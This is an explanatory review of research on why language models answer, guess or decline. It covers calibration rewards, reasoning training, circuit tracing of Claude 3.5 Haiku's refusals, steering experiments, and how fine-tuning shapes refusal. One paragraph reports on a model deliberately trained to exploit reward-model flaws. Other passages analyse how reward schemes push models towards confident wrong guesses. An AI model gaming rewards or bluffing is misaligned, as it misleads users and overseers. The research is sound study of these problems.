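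Some penalties for inaccurate confidence would encourage the model to give wrong answers. If the researchers had used a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. The model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

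| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made that confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy, and much of the benefit carried over to other question sets.

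The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, because the other model's training did not include stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to judge that model's answers. It nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but its AUROC fell to 0.58 on the other datasets. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

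RLCR does not teach a model to decline. The expected reward for answering, p², is never negative, so a low-confidence answer always scores at least as well as no answer. A developer or user still has to decide how much confidence is enough, and the same threshold may work poorly on unfamiliar subjects, where RLCR's calibration error is still large.

### When raters cannot check the answer

These methods all need an answer key. Many requests don't have one, so developers use a reward model trained on people's choices between replies. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. But raters can apply that ranking only if they notice when an answer is wrong.

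Suppose raters notice a fraction d of wrong answers and take the rest to be right. An answer with probability p of being right then beats a refusal with probability

1 − d(1 − p)

Suppose raters prefer an answer to a refusal unless they notice an error in it. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, they will prefer it 20% of the time if they notice every error, and 76% of the time if they notice three errors in ten. If they notice fewer than half of all errors, they will usually prefer an answer to a refusal, however unlikely the answer is to be right. A reward model trained on these choices will score confident guesses higher than refusals, and a chat model trained on those scores will learn to guess.

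Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards of this kind bias models towards confident, definitive answers, but the available experiments don't show a consistent effect on refusals. In the Tülu 3 models, preference training increased abstention for most kinds of question. Wei and colleagues included preference training as a comparison. After it, Llama without documents declined 21.5% of the time instead of 14.8%, but it also got more questions wrong and far fewer right. Qwen's refusal rate hardly changed. Preference training can evidently make refusals more or less common, depending on which replies raters compare and which errors they notice.

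### What reasoning training does to refusals

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers usually train them on problems with checkable answers, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, and because every training problem normally has an answer, a refusal never earns a point.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect using math problems that cannot be solved. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made them by removing a condition from competition problems or making it vague, for example by changing the numbers from 1 to 2,015 into "some positive integers". The researchers trained four models on ordinary problems, and all four then declined unanswerable ones less often. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B declined 30% of one set of unanswerable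 word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for declining to answer them. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture for three of the models.

| Model | Unanswerable math declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
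| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

The fourth and smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, went only from 0% to 4% on the word problems and needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to improve substantially. On most other math tests, the mixture reduced accuracy by five points or less.

Shi and colleagues say that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward did not train that directly, because a model earned nothing for declining a question that has an answer, even if it could not find that answer. The best policy was therefore to decline questions that were probably defective and guess at all the others. The factual test contained only questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

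The training labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and found that about 87% had produced a suitable unanswerable problem, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing a problem it could have solved.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar loss in published models. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the chat models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on math and science questions. These two models learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, so their losses do not show the direct effect of a reward. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its last training stage rewarded verifiably correct answers, and abstention fell after that stage.

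Letting a model reason longer did not restore the lost refusals. When the researchers raised s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable math problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often fail to decline unsolvable problems even though they internally distinguish them from solvable ones.

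### Refusals that depend on an instruction

In reinforcement learning, the prompt may determine whether a model ever declines to answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, using two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. For questions with short answers, they gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so declining scores better on average only when the model's chance of being right is below 10%. A quarter of the math problems in the training data were unanswerable.

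Even this small reward for declining had a large effect. In one version of the training, Qwen3-4B's error rate on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its accuracy rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, where it had been right less than 3% of the time, its error rate fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. MiMo's errors on TriviaQA fell sharply within the first 40 training steps, before its accuracy had improved much. Learning to decline seems to be easier for a model than learning to answer correctly.

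Wang and colleagues then tested whether a model would decline without being told that it could. Only half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They conclude that the ability to decline depended on the instruction, and advise developers to include one in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.

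A possible explanation is that GRPO can make a refusal more likely only if the model sometimes produces one. If the model never declined without the instruction, all its responses to an unanswerable question would be wrong and have the same reward, so training would have nothing to reinforce. With the instruction, some responses would be refusals, and training would make them more common. The model could then learn to decline when given the instruction, while its behaviour on the half of the prompts without it stayed the same. Adding examples of uninstructed refusals before reinforcement learning might solve this, but the researchers did not test it.

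The result needs replication. The paper describes the experiment in two short paragraphs and does not name the model or give its score with the instruction present. The scoring could also have caused part of the drop to exactly zero. Without the instruction, a model might reply that a problem lacks a necessary condition, and a program that looks for "I don't know" could count this as a failure.

If the result holds, it limits what other experiments show about generalisation. Shi and colleagues added a similar instruction to every training question, so their high refusal rates may also depend on that instruction. A model can transfer refusals from math to factual questions and still fail to decline when the prompt is worded differently.

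An instruction to decline when the model doesn't know the answer is neither always necessary nor always enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined the question about Michael Batkin without one, and DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays despite being told to answer only if it knew. Whether a model declines without being told to probably depends on whether its training included refusals without such an instruction, and on whether those refusals matched the questions that the model itself couldn't answer.

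## What happens inside a chat model when it declines to answer?

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline the question about Michael Batkin. They found that the dialogue format already pushed the model towards declining, and that nothing about Batkin's name counteracted this.

### How the tracing works

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a network with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Lindsey and colleagues considered the MLPs' neurons too hard to interpret because each typically serves several unrelated functions, so they trained a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' output using 30 million features. Only a small number of these features are active at any position, and researchers label each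 feature by reading the texts that activate it.

Replacing the MLPs with the features produces a replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on a small 18-layer research model. On a test that left out the easiest tokens, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original half of the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers reuse the original's attention patterns and add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference between the copy and the original. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

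With the attention patterns fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. The total input to feature t is

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection from s to t. Error nodes and the prompt's own tokens contribute in the same way. Feature t becomes active only if the total exceeds a threshold, so a positive product promotes it and a negative one suppresses it. An attribution graph draws these products as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to one output token.

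The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the output, and the researchers group related features by hand. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by raising or lowering the activity of chosen features in the original model, which is known as steering.

### An unfamiliar name and a familiar one

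Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for the first token of the apology that Haiku gave when asked about Batkin. It shows two competing paths:

1. Features that are active in almost any dialogue between a Human and an Assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. In other texts, these features are active when the Assistant questions a user's premise or says that it has too little information.
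2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a feature for first names in general, activate "unknown name" features. These add to the activity of the "can't answer" features.
3. Meanwhile, features related to sport activate others that promote the name of some sport.
4. The "can't answer" features promote the start of an apology more strongly than the sport features promote a sport, so the apology wins.

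The path that led Haiku to produce "pickleball" when it completed plain text therefore seems to have a counterpart in the dialogue, but a stronger path overrides it. The unknown-name features also appear to be active by default, since any name would supply most of their input.

When asked about Michael Jordan's sport, Haiku answers "Basketball." Features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Both the Jordan features and the general path that promotes any sport support the answer "Basketball."

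The table illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers for one "can't answer" feature that needs a total above 1 to become active.

| Source of input | Question about Batkin | Question about Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue format | +6 | +6 |
| Unknown-name features | +3 | 0 |
| Known-entity and known-answer features | 0 | −9 |
| Total | 9 | −3 |

The dialogue format alone would be enough to activate this feature. The unfamiliar name strengthens its activation, but the difference between the two cases comes from the suppression.

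An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so a graph of the Jordan answer would leave out any "can't answer" feature that had been suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the researchers found these features by comparing the two prompts and looking at features active in at least one of them. This works when someone already has a suitable pair of prompts, but it doesn't show what else may have been suppressed.

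### Changing the features

If known-answer features hold back the refusal, activating them for Batkin should make the model answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried this, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the model answered "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. It reports the same result when the unknown-name or "can't answer" features were suppressed directly.

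The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest doubt but are not the full apology that Batkin's name produced. The instruction to answer in one word may have made an apology less likely, although the Batkin prompt included the same instruction.

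Haiku also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers. The graph again showed dialogue features and unknown-name features activating the "can't answer" group. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the model invented a paper, and the effect grew as they increased the activation.

One result did not fit, because activating the unknown-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline. Perhaps Jordan's own features suppressed them too strongly, or perhaps the unknown-name features matter less than the graph suggests. Lindsey and colleagues also report that they generally had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the explanation.

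The interventions support some parts of the account better than others. The researchers held features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on other features before that layer had to agree with the graph. Changes in the model's reply are better evidence because the procedure doesn't guarantee them. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually changed whole groups of features at once and used whichever layer gave the largest effect. In a more systematic comparison with the original model, the replacement model predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later but much less well many layers later.

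The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it had worked. There is good evidence that known-answer features can prevent Haiku from declining to answer these questions, but weaker evidence about how much of the refusal this circuit accounts for and how often the model uses it.

### What "default" means here

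Refusal is the default in Haiku in the sense that the dialogue format by itself activates the "can't answer" features, and something must suppress them before the model can answer. The model can still answer nearly every question, as long as most questions are about familiar things. The network both promotes and suppresses refusal while computing a single token, so it doesn't draft a refusal and then withdraw it.

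The default refusal also depends on the dialogue format. The model declines because it does not recognize a name, and the circuit shows no sign that the model searches its stored facts and finds nothing. A familiar name can therefore suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact. This seems to have happened when Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper that other people wrote.

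Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the "can't answer" features are on by default for any prompt in the dialogue format. The connection from the dialogue features makes this plausible, but the graphs they describe for this behaviour come from a few factual questions about named people. A request for a poem might activate the same features and then suppress them, or it might never activate them strongly.

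### Do the features matter at their normal strength?

A strong enough push may make a model decline through connections it does not ordinarily use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this possibility on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had found one feature in this model that responds to unknown entities and another that responds to known ones.

Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature worked as expected, raising the share of 400 questions about unknown entities that the model declined from 33% to 79%. On 400 new questions, Che and Li then changed the feature only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while setting it to the far higher level reached under strong steering raised abstention by 12 points.

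They also swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. They copied a feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity one to measure how much abstention this added, and did the reverse to measure how much it removed. Besides the two features, they tested a broader familiarity direction, the difference between the network's average activity for known and unknown entities. The table gives each effect as a share of the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question.

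| What the researchers exchanged | Abstention added to known entities | Abstention removed from unknown entities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, familiarity direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, familiarity direction | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two individual features had an effect reliably different from zero. The broader directions had larger effects, which differed between Llama and Gemma. In Llama, giving a known entity an unknown entity's value along the direction was almost enough to make the model decline to answer. Removing that value from an unknown entity changed little, possibly because other parts of the network carry the same information and compensate. Gemma depended more on the direction, but the direction alone reproduced only about a quarter of the difference between known and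 unknown entities.

These results don't refute the account of Haiku, because Haiku is a different model and the researchers steered groups of features in it. The attribution graph also provides separate evidence, since it starts from the features' normal activity. But the graph describes the replacement model, and the tests on Haiku itself needed unusually strong changes. Swapping the features' natural values between the Batkin and Jordan prompts would test more directly whether Haiku ordinarily relies on these features.

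The unexpected result with Haiku's unknown-name features also has a parallel in Gemma 2 2B. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a feature in the chat version that was active for 88% of their invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model decline more often. A probe separated the invented entities from the real ones perfectly, but pushing the network along the average difference between the two groups made the model decline less often. Many of the invented names, such as a country called Norlandia, were easy to recognise as invented. Even so, a signal that identifies unknown entities almost perfectly may have little influence on whether the model declines.

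### Is declining the default in other models?

Several groups have rebuilt the tracing method for small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations report that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. They also warn that error nodes often block the tracing, and that each graph describes one run on one prompt rather than a general procedure. Most of the newer evidence about refusal comes from other methods.

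Some of it agrees with the account of Haiku. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma 4 12B about well-known, obscure and invented Polish athletes. Pushing the network's activity towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up fluent biographies. Random pushes of the same size never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

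Familiarity can therefore both trigger and suppress refusal in this model, more completely than in the Jordan experiment. But Brzezinka applied the push at every token and computed the direction from the same athletes used in the test. The experiment shows that the direction can strongly affect refusal, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to answer. It also doesn't show that refusal is the default, since a model that answered unless it detected an unfamiliar name could respond to the pushes in the same way.

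Brzezinka also tested the largest model from each of three other families: Bielik and PLLuM, which their developers adapted to Polish, and Qwen3. Each model gave 1,600 answers, a quarter of them about invented people and places, and none declined. Yet a probe on each model's activity distinguished real entities from invented ones well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A familiarity signal therefore doesn't guarantee that a chat model will decline anything. Gemma 4 declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on the person's profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. If it declines by default, it seems to do so much more for people than for places.

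A study of ten chat models from five families suggests a different order of events. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

Δ = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention

If Δ is positive, the model favours answering. The sign of Δ matched the model's actual behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Because each component of the network adds to or subtracts from Δ, the researchers could look for the components that mattered most. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

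In this account, abstaining looks like a late correction to an answer already under way, whereas Haiku must suppress a default refusal before it can answer. The two findings may be compatible, because Nguyen and colleagues selected components by how much their effects differed between answerable and unanswerable questions. That search would miss a component that pushed equally towards declining in every dialogue, as Haiku's dialogue features seem to do. Nguyen and colleagues also used different questions. Some had no definite answer and others were about texts that lacked the necessary information, so the model could not have decided whether to answer just by recognising a name.

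*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. Kazei asked the model 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. The model got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. The model seems to decline in response to a date in the question rather than because it fails to recognise something.

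Kazei then looked for features that distinguished refusals from wrong answers. Several were active mainly in refusals, and one of them made the model more likely to write "As", the first word of its usual opening, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, as one would expect if the model produces them by the same process as right answers, but without the fact. But the set of features captured only about half of the variation in the network's activity, so the search could have missed a feature that marks wrong answers.

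Steering in Qwen3-1.7B also shows how much depends on the first word. Steering strongly towards refusal made 97% of the wrong answers begin like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the network's activity had about the same effect. Steering strongly the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of the right answers intact. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins and has little effect on whether the model can retrieve the fact.

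This is also a reason for caution with Haiku, because the Batkin graph explains only the first token of the apology. Fine-tuning may make Haiku much more likely to finish a refusal once it has begun one, but the graph does not trace how the refusal continues.

Kazei suggests that fine-tuning determines a model's default, and groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly. But that figure describes only the model's replies, not the circuit behind them, and a model that answers by default could decline just as often if a recent date triggered refusal strongly enough.

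## Did fine-tuning build the refusal or connect parts the base model already had?

Researchers found the circuit behind Haiku's default refusal in the fine-tuned model, so the circuit does not show which of its features and connections already existed at the end of pretraining. There are three main hypotheses about what fine-tuning changed.

The connection hypothesis is that pretraining had already produced a detector of unfamiliar subjects, and fine-tuning connected it to the words for declining to answer. The construction hypothesis is that fine-tuning built machinery that the base model lacked. A base model can write both careful characters and bluffers, and the selection hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes it write the assistant as a careful one.

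| Hypothesis | What researchers should find in the base model | What they should find in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | A signal for unfamiliar subjects that has little effect on whether the text expresses doubt | The same signal, now affecting refusal |
| Construction | No counterpart to the features that trigger refusal | New features that the refusals depend on |
| Selection | Refusals when the prompt describes a careful speaker | Refusals that vary with the assistant's other traits and with how the prompt describes it |

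The hypotheses are compatible. Fine-tuning could select a careful character and also build a new feature that takes its input from a detector the base model already had.

### A detector in the base model

The main evidence that fine-tuning connected parts the base model already had comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences about them, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded entities with exactly one right answer.

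This procedure classifies names rather than individual facts, so a player can count as known even if the model has no information about when he was born. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may guess some attributes correctly, or have information about an entity but fail on the attributes they chose.

They then searched for features using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a larger network's activity at one layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Google had published such dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2, trained on the base models' activity as they read pretraining text. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names:

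unknown separation score = f(unknown) − f(known)

Here f is the share of names in the group for which the feature is active. A feature active for every unknown name and no known name scores 1. The known separation score reverses the subtraction.

The researchers computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest score. Suppose one feature scores 0.8 for players, films and songs but 0.1 for cities, while another scores 0.5 for all four. The second ranks higher because it works for every type. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

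The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the unknown-entity feature responds to "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men", and the known-entity feature responds to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". In a test on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of the titles and its known-entity feature for 6%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half of the titles.

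Familiar names are also easier to predict, so the features might respond to predictable text rather than to stored knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text by comparing each feature's activity with the probability the network had given the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.07 for the known-entity feature and 0.00 for the unknown-entity feature.

They call these correlations negligible, but the known-entity feature was active on only 0.6% of tokens, which limits how large a correlation over all tokens can be. For a simple on-off feature active on that share of tokens, the correlation would be only about 0.08 even if those tokens were one standard deviation more predictable than the rest. The test is better evidence for the unknown-entity feature than for the known-entity one. Comparing only names would be more informative.

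### Using the base model's features to steer the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these directions affected refusals in the chat versions. If x is the network's activity at one token and d is the feature's direction, steering replaces x with

x + αd

where α sets the strength. They applied this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, using 100 questions about unknown entities. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B already declined some of these questions. Steering with the unknown-entity feature brought refusals close to 100% for all four types of entity. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. For comparison, they also steered with ten random features.

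They also removed the unknown-entity direction from the network. For each matrix W that writes to the network's running activity, they subtracted the part that lies along d, taken as a row vector of length 1:

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

After this change, no component could write along that direction, and refusals fell sharply. The removal is stronger evidence than the steering because it doesn't push the activity to unusual levels. But the direction may also carry other information, and losing that information could explain some of the drop.

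The researchers used values of α between 400 and 550, about twice the usual size of the network's whole activity at those layers. Their examples for the little-known player Leo Barnhorst show that stronger steering does not simply produce a firmer refusal. Without steering, the model says that he was born in Berlin. At 200 it says that it has no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it could not find anyone by that name. At 500 it calls him a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changes his name to Leo Barnhart.

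The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals. Two later studies tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Che and Li found no reliable effect when they swapped the natural values of such features between matched questions, and Galeone and colleagues could not increase refusals by amplifying a feature that identified invented entities. The base model contains a signal for unfamiliar names, and a strong change along its direction can alter refusals in the chat model, but it is less certain that the chat model depends on this signal in ordinary use.

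### What the detector does before fine-tuning

A detector of unfamiliar names would be useful to a base model if it helped predict text. Ferrando and colleagues found one possible use in how Gemma 2 retrieves facts. Some attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, copy an entity's attributes from its name to the place where the model uses them. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads that did most of this copying attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to names, even known ones, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it.

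The size of this effect also varied between models. The leading unknown-entity feature reduced average attention significantly more than nine of ten random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked feature in Gemma 2 9B reduced it significantly more than nine of the ten, so several features may produce the effect in this larger model.

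This complicates the connection hypothesis. Fine-tuning may have connected the detector directly to the words for declining, or it may have taught the model to decline when it retrieves no attributes for the name. In the second case, the detector contributes to refusal only by suppressing retrieval. Steering with the unknown-entity feature would increase refusals either way.

The same study includes a feature from an earlier Gemma chat model that predicted, before the model answered, whether it would get a question wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In web text, the feature is active in news reports that the cause of a fire remains under investigation, or that police did not disclose someone's condition. The chat model may therefore be reusing a general concept of missing information that it learned from such reports. However, the researchers did not test whether the base model also had the feature.

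### What fine-tuning adds

Ferrando and colleagues' main method used dictionaries from the base model, so it could not have found mechanisms that fine-tuning created. It would have identified a detector already in the base model whether or not fine-tuning had also built a new one.

When the researchers who traced Haiku's circuits studied refusals of harmful requests, they found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text. They suggest that a network learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects these into more general "harmful request" features, which then trigger a refusal. On this account, fine-tuning builds new features by connecting ones the base model already had.

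Knowledge refusals might have developed in a similar way, with features for unfamiliar names and undisclosed facts feeding a newer "can't answer" feature. But the researchers proposed the rewiring only for harmful requests. The observation is also ambiguous, because a dictionary trained on text without dialogues will tend to lack features that are active mainly in dialogues, even if the network has them.

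The same researchers found a clearer case of connection in a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents. A feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the dialogue format. They think fine-tuning most likely linked the feature to the dialogue format, which is similar to the link in Haiku between that format and the "can't answer" features. This finding suggests that fine-tuning can attach an existing concept to everything the assistant writes.

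### Comparing a base model with its chat model

A more direct way to look for new features is to train one dictionary on both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their dictionary, called a crosscoder, gives each feature one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. The lengths of these directions show how much each model uses the feature:

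Δ = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / (larger of the two lengths)]

If both lengths are 2, Δ is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the chat length is 2 and the base length is 0.2, Δ is 0.95. The researchers classify features with a Δ between 0.9 and 1 as belonging to the chat model alone.

An earlier version of the method made too many features look new to the chat model. Its training penalised the length of every direction, which could shrink a base direction to zero even though the base model used the feature a little. It could also assign a feature to the chat model alone when the base model represented the same thing with a combination of other features. Minder and colleagues found that most of the apparently new features had one of these problems. They replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features, which largely removed the errors.

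Some of the remaining features respond to particular reasons for refusing, and others to false statements by the user, missing information or the limits of the model's knowledge. About 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on the tokens that mark the turns of a dialogue. Haiku's dialogue features promote refusal, so fine-tuning could plausibly install a default refusal through new features at these tokens.

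The researchers tested whether the new features affected the output by adding features from the chat model to the base model's activity at a middle layer, then passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the predicted tokens differed from the chat model's own. Near the start of the reply, adding the half of the selected features that were most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. The gap near the start was more than three times as large as the gap over the whole reply, so much of what fine-tuning changes is how a reply begins.

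This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning built the refusal. However, the test covered ordinary chat requests, so it does not show that the feature for the limits of knowledge causes any refusals. The method also cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that has become active in different situations. If fine-tuning had made an old detector respond to the end of the user's turn instead of to a name, the crosscoder might classify it as new.

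Marks and colleagues point out that less than 1% of the features in this comparison were specific to the chat model. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features, but a small number of new ones could be enough to control a refusal. They also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

### Base models that already refuse

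Base models already refuse many harmful requests, which suggests that fine-tuning does not have to build refusal from scratch. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both kinds of model refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuning seemed to strengthen a mechanism that was already present, and a direction taken from a chat model could both cause and prevent refusals in a base model.

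Recent pretraining text contains replies from ChatGPT and other assistants, so a base model may have learned to refuse by imitating them. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, did not fit the pattern of fine-tuning reinforcing an existing mechanism. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, however, one of its authors reports a result for Pythia 12B, which was also trained on older text. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user's and assistant's turns. When the prompt also described an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, the model refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent.

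The description did not tell the model to refuse anything, so its effect supports the selection hypothesis. But these are safety refusals, and a base model can recognise a request for a bomb from its wording. A refusal for lack of knowledge must also depend on what the network has stored. None of the eight base models in the Classical Chinese study expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar subjects, although the researchers did not prompt them with a description of a careful assistant.

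### Choosing a careful character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the most developed version of the selection hypothesis. In this model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the Assistant to give a particular response to a prompt should therefore make it more like the sort of character who would respond that way, even in other situations.

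A strict version treats fine-tuning as a way of updating probabilities:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose a base model gives a 10% probability to a careful assistant and 90% to a bluffing one. The careful assistant declines half of all obscure questions, and the bluffer declines 1%. After one example of the assistant declining an obscure question, the probability of the careful one rises from 10% to 85%. After a second, it is above 99%. This would explain how a modest number of examples could change a model's behaviour on many subjects. Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to say that fine-tuning only shifts probabilities between characters the base model already has, partly because fine-tuned models have features that base models lack.

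The difference between Haiku's two replies about Batkin fits this account, because only the dialogue contains a careful assistant. But the connection hypothesis explains the difference equally well if fine-tuning connected the detector to refusal only in the dialogue format.

The persona selection model does not by itself explain how the assistant comes to decline the right questions, because human writing contains no record of what the network has stored. Kang and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed that examples of declining do not teach this by themselves either. A careful character drawn from human writing should have declined more of the hard questions in that experiment.

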